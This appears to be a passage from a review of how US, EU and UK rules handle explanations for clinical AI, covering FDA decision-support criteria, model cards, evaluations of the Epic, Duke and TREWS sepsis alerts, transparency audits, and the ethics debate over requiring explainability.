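Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support as a device if it fails the test. A manufacturer can therefore still sell a model that is too opaque to meet the fourth criterion by taking it through the FDA's rules for devices. An image classifier fails the first criterion, so explaining it well does not make it exempt.

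The test creates an odd incentive, because a company with a readable but poorly validated score may avoid the FDA review that a company with a well-validated network has to go through.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA published a revision on 6 January 2026 without public consultation. According to the preamble in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a version dated 29 January replaced it. The FDA commissioner presented the 6 January revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

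For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These items all describe the product, so a doctor could read every one and still not know why the software recommended a drug for a particular patient, which is the kind of basis the law seems to refer to.

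An interpretable model makes it easier for a doctor to review the basis for a result. She can recalculate the result of a short logistic regression, but with a SHAP chart for a large network she can only check whether the listed findings are correct. The statute does not specify which of these checks counts as a review of the basis.

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the revision moved this point to the fourth criterion because a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. According to the National Law Review, the agency also considers how automated the software is, and one passage in the guidance still places time-critical software under the third criterion.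 The change makes little practical difference because software has to meet all four criteria. Covington criticizes the guidance for not defining "time critical" and for leaving out tools that patients use themselves.

The FDA's reasoning is consistent with what intensive-care clinicians said in the Toronto interviews. If a nurse has only one minute, an explanation that takes three minutes to check cannot support independent review.

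### Product labels for predictive tools

The 2024 transparency principles of the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA cover a device's intended use, development and performance. They also cover its logic, meaning how it reached a result, but only when that information is available. The principles are guidance, and patients cannot use them to demand anything from a hospital.

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health record tools that learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. It sets conditions that record software must meet for certification by ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers do not have to include such tools, but must give users information about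 any they supply.

This information consists of "source attributes", also known as a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the card must list the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, uses for which the tool is unsuitable, and descriptions of the training and test data. It must also state whether the tool uses certain demographic or social data. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to provide these facts in plain language, on the screen or through a link. In a February letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

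The requirement may soon disappear. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would delete all the model-card requirements. HTI-5 was still a proposal in late August 2026, so those requirements remained in force. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* indicates that the revised criterion would apply as soon as a final rule takes effect.

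Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC justifies removing the model card requirements by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation. The first reason is weaker because model cards are not only for doctors at the bedside. A hospital's purchasing committee might read a card once, see that the developers trained the tool only on adults, and decide not to use it for children. Counting how often doctors open the card would miss that benefit.

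### The British recommendations

The MHRA set up Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 as an advisory body without legal powers. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after the public research described earlier. One of the three chapters is about trust, transparency and predictability.

According to HTN, a health-technology news outlet, this chapter calls for more transparency about AI in patients' care and, separately, for transparency towards device users. It also recommends better communication about safety concerns to patients and professionals. The government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), says that patients want to know when AI is part of their care and that the Commission proposes a "proportionate approach" to informing them.

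Keeping patients informed in this way does not require giving them reasons for a result. The word "proportionate" also leaves open whether every patient should be told about every tool. A hospital could reasonably mention a cancer-detection tool during a consultation and list its appointment software on a public notice.

The announcement also proposes accessible public information modelled on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show reported side effects of medicines, and recommends stronger enforcement powers for the regulator. On publication, the government and the MHRA promised to consider the recommendations and respond formally later. The recommendations do not themselves create duties for manufacturers or hospitals, or rights for patients.

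### One sepsis alert under three systems

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys a sepsis alert from its electronic records supplier. The software reads recorded vital signs and laboratory results, and warns a nurse when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis passes 30%. For a 78-year-old woman, it displays a risk of 42% and lists high lactate and low blood pressure as the main reasons. The nurse calls a doctor, who decides whether to start antibiotics.

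In the EU, the alert would very likely be a medical device that needs outside assessment. A version new to the market after 2 August 2028 would need the instructions and the design for human oversight that Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require, unless the Commission has limited those duties for devices. The hospital would have to choose competent people to supervise it. The list of reasons might help the company show that staff can interpret the output, but the Act does not specifically require such a list.

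The woman would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because a ward alert for possible sepsis is not emergency triage. She could use the GDPR to request her personal data, which probably include the stored risk score. Because the doctor decided on the treatment, the hospital would probably not have to explain the model's logic to her.

In the US, the alert would probably count as a medical device even though it shows the reasons behind it, because sepsis can kill within hours and the FDA is likely to regard the decision as time-critical. While HTI-1 remains in force, the records company would also have to give its users a model card, but not for a model that the hospital had built itself. Neither the FDA's test nor HTI-1 gives the woman a right to know why the alert went off.

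In the UK, the MHRA would regulate the alert as a medical device, and the joint principles would encourage the manufacturer to publish its purpose, performance and limits. The Commission's proposals might later lead the hospital to tell patients that it uses such software. The judgment against Dun & Bradstreet does not bind British courts because it came after the UK left the EU. Britain also now has its own version of the rules on automated decisions.

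Small changes in how the hospital uses the alert have large legal effects:

| Change | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emergency department uses the score to decide whom to see first | Article 86 probably applies | Still likely to be a device | No new right to reasons from the Commission's proposals |
| The software orders treatment without a clinician's decision | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 probably apply | Exemption even less likely | British rules on automated decisions may apply |
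| The software suggests patients for a routine check next month and shows how it chose them | Still likely to be a device | Exemption possible if the software meets all four criteria | Still likely to be a device |

If the software ordered antibiotics by itself, the hospital would need a legal basis for making an automated decision based on health data. The woman could demand an explanation and ask for a person to review the decision. The hospital might tell her that the model used her lactate and blood pressure, and that with a normal lactate her predicted risk would have been 22%, below the threshold. Showing her the network's weights would not meet the Court's standard.

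### Whether anyone understands or uses the information

Legal texts set out what a company has to provide, and audits of what manufacturers publish can check whether it did, but neither can show that a nurse understood the information or acted differently because of it. The American test depends on what the software is intended to let a professional do, so a product could pass even if most doctors accept its recommendations without opening the explanation.

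The EU's rules on staff training have a similar gap. As amended by the Omnibus, Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could run a course on automation bias and still have doctors who follow wrong advice from an AI system.

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were less accurate even when the explanations exposed the model's bias. A manufacturer could present the same kind of explanation to a regulator as a safeguard.

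Regulators could ask for evidence of how users perform, as well as documents. Before approving the sepsis alert, for instance, they could require a test in which nurses see correct and incorrect warnings and identify the patients for whom the tool is unsuitable. If the nurses could not do this with the manual and explanation in front of them, the manufacturer would have to change the display or the instructions.

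## Explanations in systems used in hospitals

Hospital AI products differ widely in what they show users. Some image-reading products only move urgent scans up the radiologist's list. Others mark a suspicious region, display a risk score or list the measurements behind an alert. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging AI and found that 15 did not mention explanations. In three more, developers used methods such as Grad-CAM but did not show the results to clinicians. Of the remaining two, one gave radiologists heat maps and the other gave health workers boxes with confidence scores. None of the 20 studies tested whether users understood what they were shown or decided differently because of it.

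There is more evidence about alerts for sepsis. Researchers have studied three American systems in daily use, and each presents its predictions differently.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression that produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Because it was proprietary, it was a black box by Rudin's definition, despite its simple form.

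University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021. The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, and only about 12% of the alerts were for patients with sepsis. Epic had reported better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

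One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so their suspicion could raise the score. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, but only 63% using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% using data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case the last is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

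If an alert's explanation had listed "antibiotics ordered" as the main reason, a doctor could have seen that the alert added little to what she already knew. But she could not have used individual alerts to work out how much of the model's accuracy depended on such orders. Researchers found that out by withholding the later data.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. They tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each system's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

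| Health system | AUC | Score at the threshold | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 30 would be above the threshold in Michigan and Oregon but below it at the other two sites. A doctor who changes jobs therefore needs local figures to interpret a score, and cannot rely on what it meant at her last hospital.

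The second version uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than the first version's logistic regression, and it outperformed the first at every site. This is weak evidence that the first version's readability had reduced its accuracy, because Epic also corrected faults in that version's method and added the local retraining.

During a patient's first hour in hospital, the new model's scores are unreliable unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The clinicians in the Toronto interviews wanted to know when a model might fail. A simple message such as "no reliable score until the blood count arrives" would meet that request without feature attribution.

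False alarms remain common. Over a 12-hour period, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but this does not make the rest more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the model changed how many patients died.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch on 5 November 2018, after more than two years of preparation. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes it as the first full-scale deep-learning system in routine care and divides the work of introducing it into eight steps.

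*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study with emergency physicians and rapid-response nurses, reports that the system's developers replaced a continuous risk value on the display with three brightly coloured levels (low, medium and high) to reduce the mental load on users. Nurses monitor the display, assess the patients it flags and pass their assessment to the emergency physicians.

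The physician therefore hears reasons from a colleague. If the nurse says that the patient is confused and has falling blood pressure, the physician can check both at the bedside. But these reasons come from the nurse rather than the network, so the conversation doesn't test whether the network works properly.

Duke's team also wrote a one-page "model facts" label covering the system's purpose, tested accuracy, directions for use and warnings. The label can help nurses judge whether the tool suits their ward, but it does not explain why a particular patient's level has turned red.

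*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, reports that during the six-month pilot of Sepsis Watch, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and seven a day were at high risk. It also says that care improved, but the figures it cites (62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours and 90% having blood cultures taken on time) date from before the launch by its own account, so they cannot show an improvement.

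### TREWS and its starred measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, comes closest to the feature attributions described earlier. Its alert page lists the measurements in the model with their values and puts a star beside the most important ones. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, explain how the software chooses them. It replaces one value at a time with the population average, recalculates the risk and ranks the values by

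importance of value i = | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to the average) |

where f(x) is the patient's predicted risk. Suppose that risk is 42%. It would be 22% with an average lactate and 54% with an average white cell count. The changes are 20 and 12 points, so both values might get a star, although the lactate raised the risk and the white cell count lowered it. Like the tests that remove one fact at a time from a written case, the formula also underrates measurements that carry the same information. Users saw only the stars, without numbers or a ranking.

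Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had too little time at work to explore features such as the importance measures, and did not think that understanding the system's logic in a particular case would change their decision.

They had come to trust TREWS in other ways, by watching how it behaved with different patients and hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it. Many had seen how the developers built and tested it. Staff could also question the development team and ask for changes to the interface and the alert's sensitivity. At their request, the system raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so a doctor who went to the bedside would usually find something to check.

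In Toronto, by contrast, all ten clinicians asked for the features behind a prediction, but they were imagining an unfamiliar tool. The TREWS users knew their tool and could compare its alerts with visible signs of illness. TREWS had also replaced an older alert that annoyed them by repeatedly flagging the same patients, which probably made TREWS more welcome.

Some clinicians also wrongly assumed that TREWS checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the old alert did. It had instead learned combinations of signs from past patients. A doctor who misunderstood this might dismiss a correct alert because no single value looked abnormal. Clinicians can therefore need an explanation even when they are content without one.

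The interviews covered only people at one hospital who agreed to take part, and two of the researchers had helped develop the underlying score. Staff who ignored the system may have been less willing to talk about it.

Usage data from five hospitals make it unlikely that most staff ignored TREWS. Over two years, the system screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within one hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues report that users of most alert systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%.

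### Whether the stars made a difference

These are the three systems side by side:

| | Epic Sepsis Model | Sepsis Watch | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression, later boosted trees | Deep learning | Machine learning on measurements over time |
| Presentation of the prediction | Score from 0 to 100 | Three coloured levels | List of values, with stars for the most important |
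| First response | Depends on the hospital | Rapid-response nurse | Nurse or physician treating the patient |
| Evidence of use | 13% of alerts acknowledged at one health system in 2023 | Interviews with nurses and physicians | 89% of alerts evaluated at five hospitals |

The stars may not explain the difference between 13% and 89%. The TREWS page asked physicians to confirm, dismiss or pause each alert, which they could do without looking at the stars. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which reports the 13%, attributes it to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. TREWS also differed from Epic's model in its training data, its definition of sepsis and the support it received from hospitals.

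The article reports that patients with sepsis died less often, recovered sooner from organ failure and received antibiotics faster with TREWS. It calls the research a trial, but it was an observational study without random assignment, so other differences between the patients or their care may have contributed. Every alert page had stars, so these outcomes can't be compared with those of patients whose alerts were the same but had no stars. The article describes the early involvement of nurses and intensive-care doctors as a major reason for the better results.

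Observers can see whether staff respond quickly, let alerts pile up or go to the bedside before deciding. Software logs add exact times, and they can record each click if users have to open an explanation. They cannot show whether users read the explanation, and they record nothing about the use of stars that are always on the screen.

A hospital could measure the effect of the stars by hiding them on a random half of the alerts while leaving the model, training and workflow unchanged. Doctors evaluated about 28,000 TREWS alerts. With 14,000 in each half, a difference of two percentage points in how often doctors confirmed sepsis would be distinguishable from chance if the alerts were independent. The same doctor handles many alerts, so they are not quite independent, but a difference of a few points should still be detectable. Researchers could then check the patients' records to see whether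 the stars had led doctors to confirm the right alerts.

### What manufacturers publish

The TREWS users valued information about how developers had built and tested the system. One emergency physician wanted to know which population developers had used to build the model and whether the patients in its validation resembled her own. Public documents do not provide this information for most authorized products.

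| Products audited | What the auditors looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 691 FDA-authorized devices, to July 2023 | Study design, size of the training set, patients' demographics | Missing for 47%, 53% and 96% |
| About 900 FDA-authorized devices, to August 2024 | A clinical performance study | Available for 56% |
| 1,012 FDA device summaries, to December 2024 | 17 items on development and performance | 3.3 items reported on average |
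| 1,357 FDA-authorized devices, to December 2025 | A registered prospective trial; a test of clinical effectiveness | 2.5% of devices; three devices |
| 14 European radiology products | 55 questions on data, ethics, validation and use | Median score 29% |

The second row comes from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which RAPS (2025) summarizes, and the fourth comes from an August 2026 audit that HealthDay (2026) reports. One audit found that 56% of devices had a clinical study, while the other found that only three devices had been tested for effectiveness. Both can be true because a clinical study may measure only how often a device is right, and testing effectiveness requires measuring whether patients benefit, as the research on TREWS tried to do.

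Radiology accounts for more than three quarters of the devices in the 2026 audit and has especially little evidence of this kind. Only 0.3% of authorized radiology tools had a registered prospective trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

Reporting has improved slightly. In the 17-item audit, the average score rose by 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued their principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Another increase of that size would still leave most of the items missing.

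The European audit, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), gave each product 0, 0.5 or 1 point per question. Scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Most products had no public information about how the developers collected the training data or which patients it covered, and four had no published validation results. The audit covered only 14 products, all radiology software in one of the higher risk classes, so the median score may not hold for other products.

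All these audits examined public information, and manufacturers may have given regulators or hospitals much more. A low score means that outsiders cannot check a device's accuracy, not that the device is inaccurate. This is a particular problem in Europe, where *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) had to rely on vendors' own descriptions of their products. The European Commission is building a public register of devices, Eudamed, but it was not yet filled, and its design leaves out details of how products work and how manufacturers validated them. A hospital that wants those details has to ask the vendor before signing the contract.

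## The argument over whether explanation should be required

Some ethicists, doctors and computer scientists want clinicians to use an AI system only if it can explain its individual outputs. Others think that good test results are enough. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The two camps each have a leading author. Luciano Floridi wants to add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Alex John London puts accuracy above explainability. Blackman and Veerapen sort the arguments into nine themes:

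| Theme | For a requirement | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Doctors have to appraise a result critically before they use it | Medicine already uses treatments that work for unknown reasons |
| Performance | Clinicians can correct errors they understand | Giving up accuracy for explanation harms patients |
| Consent | Patients need to know which factors counted | Consent has never required knowledge of mechanisms |
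| Justice | People must be able to understand and appeal a decision | Tests can reveal bias in a black box |
| Trust | Clinicians and patients may ask for reasons before they trust | Clinicians can rely on rigorous development, and patients on their clinicians |
| Liability | Clinicians cannot justify following or rejecting unexplained advice | The advice is only one part of the assessment |
| Statute | European data protection law demands it | The decisive words are in non-binding recitals |
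| Achievability | A simplified explanation can still be genuine | Every explanation simplifies, and each audience needs a different one |
| Discovery | Explanations may reveal unknown relationships | Correlation does not imply causation, and false beliefs about mechanisms have harmed patients before |

Blackman and Veerapen searched the literature in May 2024. The objection about recitals is weaker now, because the Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 15 of the GDPR itself gives a right to an explanation.

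They conclude that arguments from fairness rule out black boxes that make decisions on their own, but that no argument makes explanation necessary when a clinician decides. They complain that some supporters of a requirement treat every use of a black box as an automated decision. This leaves the harder question of whether a clinician may take a model's advice when no explanation for it is available.

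### Judging advice about one patient

The case for requiring explanation starts from the clinician's responsibility. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that even a fully validated system makes errors. Some are random, because medical data are noisy, and others are systematic and affect patients whom the training data did not represent. If the doctor can see which factors led to a recommendation, she can check whether they make sense for this patient. Without reasons, she has no good way to decide whether to trust the system or her own judgment when they disagree, and she may follow the system to avoid blame.

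*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show how an explanation could help. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department tired and mildly confused. A triage system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The model relied heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis, but she had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart.

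If the display had listed the patient's normal pulse as the main reason for the low risk rating, a doctor who knew about the beta-blocker could have discounted the rating at once. The doctor has a relevant fact that the model did not use properly, but she can apply it only if she knows that the pulse affected the rating.

Blackman and Veerapen argue against this kind of need, though their argument is about treatment recommendations. They say that a clinician who has other knowledge to base a plan on can explain her own reasons, and one who has none could not assess the system's explanation anyway. The doctor in the beta-blocker case falls between the two, because she knows too little to diagnose sepsis on her own but enough to recognize a bad reason for ruling it out.

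The case is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens. Amann and colleagues concede that explanations mostly help with systematic errors, and that physicians will rarely have time to work out in depth why they disagree with a system. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed a model's bias did not prevent most of the harm.

### Reasons for consent and for contesting a result

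Informed consent requires understandable information about a procedure and its risks. Amann and colleagues argue that a patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system may reasonably ask for reasons her doctor cannot give. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which the physician follows accurate advice she does not understand and the patient follows the physician.

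The recommendation may also contain a value judgement. Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, give the example of a model that recommends chemotherapy because it ranks a longer life above a more comfortable one, regardless of what the patient wants. Amann and colleagues therefore want patients to be able to find out whether a system's goals match their own.

This is a strong reason to tell patients what a model was built to achieve, but a weak one to give them feature attributions. If the model predicts survival, a patient can't learn from a SHAP chart that the developers left out comfort. The developers could state this in the manual, and her doctor could then discuss the alternatives with her.

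In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm start from a patient's right to contest a diagnosis and ask what information she would need to do so effectively. Their four dimensions are the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and health professionals. In a later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), they derive 14 information requirements from the right to contest.

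A hospital could supply much of this information even for a black-box system. It could tell a patient that the system used her 2019 scan instead of last week's, that it performs worse in women under 40, and that no radiologist looked at the image. Each fact gives her a reason to object, but none explains how the network reached its result. Contestability is therefore a good reason to require disclosure, but only some of that disclosure is explanation in the narrower sense. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

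Informing patients also does little unless someone reconsiders the result. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* points out that a patient's legal right to express her view of an automated decision does not oblige anyone to act on that view. In a lecture, Holm (2024) also proposes rights to a second opinion and to care without AI.

A useful challenge to the software's diagnosis needs other evidence or another person, because questioning the software itself is not enough. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test in which researchers asked ten language models "Are you sure?" after a diagnosis, without adding clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

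Patients may want these safeguards even if they do not ask for them. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, a study with 50 women, between 20% and 24% put bias, responsibility or contestability among the things they cared about most. Some of the others did not vote for these items because they thought any screening service should address them by default.

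### Finding out what went wrong

After serious harm, a legal duty of candour requires British hospitals to tell the patient what is known about the incident and to apologize. Ibrahim and Hudson accept that doctors often cannot say why something went wrong, but they object to systems whose design prevents anyone from finding out. In high-risk care, they would presume it wrong to use such a system if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from justifying their decisions to patients.

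Their standard for a meaningful explanation requires the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known limits for patients like this one. It does not require the network's weights. Validation identifies those limits, so even this argument for explanation depends on good testing.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) doubt that post hoc explanations help investigators. These explanations only approximate the model, so they can hide the source of a mistake. If a product contains several black boxes, an investigator also has to combine several partial explanations.

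In Ibrahim and Hudson's case, however, the vendor also refuses to disclose how the model works, so the problem is commercial secrecy as well as the model's complexity. If the hospital had kept the inputs and had access to the same version of the software, investigators could rerun it with a pulse of 110 instead of 85. A jump in the predicted risk would show that the normal pulse had kept the rating low. To make errors traceable like this, a regulator would have to require stored inputs, preserved versions and access for investigators. Clinicians would not need an on-screen explanation when they make the decision.

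### The case for testing instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create trust, make a model's reasoning transparent or reduce bias when clinicians use them for individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, inside and outside the institution that built the model, as a more direct way to reach the same goals. They do not rule out better methods in the future, but they caution against requiring explanation.

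Babic and colleagues fear that requiring explanations would do harm. Post hoc explanations may have no causal connection with the prediction, so a doctor who reads them gets what they call "ersatz understanding", believing she understands the model better when she does not. She may also fit the explanations into a story of her own. Medicine has a long record of practices that seemed to make sense and later proved useless or harmful.

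This criticism does not apply to interpretable models, which Babic and colleagues would prefer for some decisions. They accept Rudin's main claim that simple models can perform as well as complex ones on structured data, but expect simple models to be less accurate with images and genetic sequences.

Blackman and Veerapen argue more generally that a demand for explainability can at best leave performance unchanged. The explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so

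best accuracy among explainable algorithms ≤ best accuracy among all algorithms

The best possible algorithm is at least as accurate as the best possible explainable one, but developers have limited data and choose among the models they manage to find, so the same may not be true of the models they compare. Adding a post hoc explanation to a finished model leaves its predictions unchanged, so a requirement to explain can reduce accuracy only if a regulator bans models that are hard to explain.

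The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. In their discussion of the law, Amann and colleagues accept performance alone where no explanation is possible. If Ghassemi and colleagues are right about current methods, this exception could cover many neural networks that analyze images. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the available explanations are faithful enough to the model to qualify as explanations, a question that computer tests can partly answer.

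### How far a model resembles a drug

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully knows how it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London argues that medicine should judge AI the same way, by its results. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), José Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argue that people can trust an algorithm without seeing inside it if the process that produces its outputs is reliable.

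Both arguments depend on evidence of reliability. A new drug normally has to go through randomized trials, but Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices have reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. The 2026 audit described earlier found a registered prospective trial for only 2.5% of authorized devices. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to a drug that a physician trusts because the FDA and other experts have examined it, but the examination of most AI devices has been much weaker. The comparison therefore supports a demand for trials, which they make for at least some higher-risk devices, better than it supports using today's untested products.

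A successful trial of an AI model in one hospital is weaker evidence for the next hospital than a drug trial would be, because a tablet has the same composition everywhere, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratories and record-keeping. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was far more accurate in some hospitals than in others. Each new site may therefore have to test a model again.

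Blackman and Veerapen prefer a comparison with clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion without supporting evidence, yet doctors use guidelines as one source among several. But a guideline usually states which patients it applies to. A doctor who reads that a drug is for adults with normal kidneys can see that it does not suit a patient with kidney failure. A risk score of 12% does not by itself let her make a similar check.

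### What an average hides

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 patients. The model correctly classifies 837 of the 900 patients who do not take beta-blockers (93%) but only 63 of the 100 who do (63%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, and a doctor who knows only this figure will trust the model far too much for a patient who takes beta-blockers.

Validation can solve this problem if someone thinks to test these patients separately. The manual could then warn that the model is unreliable for them, and a doctor could act on the warning without an explanation of the prediction. Blackman and Veerapen suggest that clinicians compare a patient with the people in the training data, as they would with the participants in a drug trial.

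But nobody can test every combination of drugs and conditions. With 100 patients on beta-blockers, the 63% already has a margin of error of about nine points either way. If five of the 1,000 patients take a beta-blocker and also have a pacemaker, their results give almost no indication of how well the model will work for the next such patient. A doctor may still know from physiology that these patients' pulse is misleading, and a faithful explanation of the prediction would let her use that knowledge.

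Validation can even make a harmful model look accurate. Quinn and colleagues describe a model that wrongly classifies treatment as futile. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the predictions. An explanation might not expose the error, since the listed reasons could all be signs of severe illness. A trial could expose it by comparing the survival of patients whose doctors used the model with that of patients whose doctors did not.

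Babic and colleagues propose letting users ask what the model would output for different inputs. They offer this as an alternative to explainability, but an answer such as "with a pulse of 110, the predicted risk would be 35%" is a counterfactual explanation in the sense used here. It avoids their objection to post hoc reasons because it comes from the model itself and not from an approximation. Letting users ask such questions looks like the best solution to the beta-blocker problem, provided the doctor has time to ask and thinks of the right question.

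### Whether doctors meet the standard

Opponents of requiring explanation also object that people demand more of it from machines than from doctors. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have some symptom that doctors never explain in biomedical terms. Doctors diagnose some diseases as idiopathic, meaning without a known cause, and others by ruling out the alternatives. Patients still consent to treatment based on such diagnoses.

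These examples confuse the cause of a disease with the reasons for a diagnosis, and a black box leaves out the reasons. A doctor who cannot say why a patient's lungs are scarring can still say that the scan shows scarring, that blood tests found no autoimmune disease, and that the patient has not worked with asbestos. A diagnosis by exclusion depends on these reasons.

Ibrahim and Hudson add that colleagues can later question a doctor about her decision. Her answers may not be faithful either, since experts cannot always explain how they reached a judgement and may produce a plausible reason afterwards. But she can respond to new questions, and a professional body can hold her responsible.

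Amann and colleagues compare AI with laboratory tests. Doctors cannot explain why one blood sample gave a particular result, but they know in general how the test works. That can be enough to catch an error. Damaged red blood cells release potassium, so a doctor who learns that a sample was damaged will distrust a high potassium result. Amann and colleagues think a general account of which inputs are important may be enough for some uses of AI, but that riskier uses need reasons for each prediction.

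A fair standard would apply to the clinician's whole decision. A doctor might say that she gave antibiotics because the patient's blood pressure had fallen, her lactate was high, and a tool that had performed well in local tests gave a warning. Those reasons justify her decision even if the tool is a black box. If the warning was her only reason, the decision is justified only as far as the tests apply to this patient. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, takes a similar middle position, combining validation in real clinical settings with practical, incomplete explanations that help a doctor and patient decide together.

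### Requirements that depend on the task and its urgency

*Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) proposes that the amount of explanation should depend on how much authority a system's output has over care, whether an error can be reversed, and how regulators classify the product. Systems that take part in clinical reasoning, such as those that recommend cancer treatment, would need full explanations. Sepsis alerts and triage tools would give brief reasons and an indication of confidence. Systems for scheduling and image preparation would need only testing and monitoring. In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, staff would act first and study the explanation afterwards.

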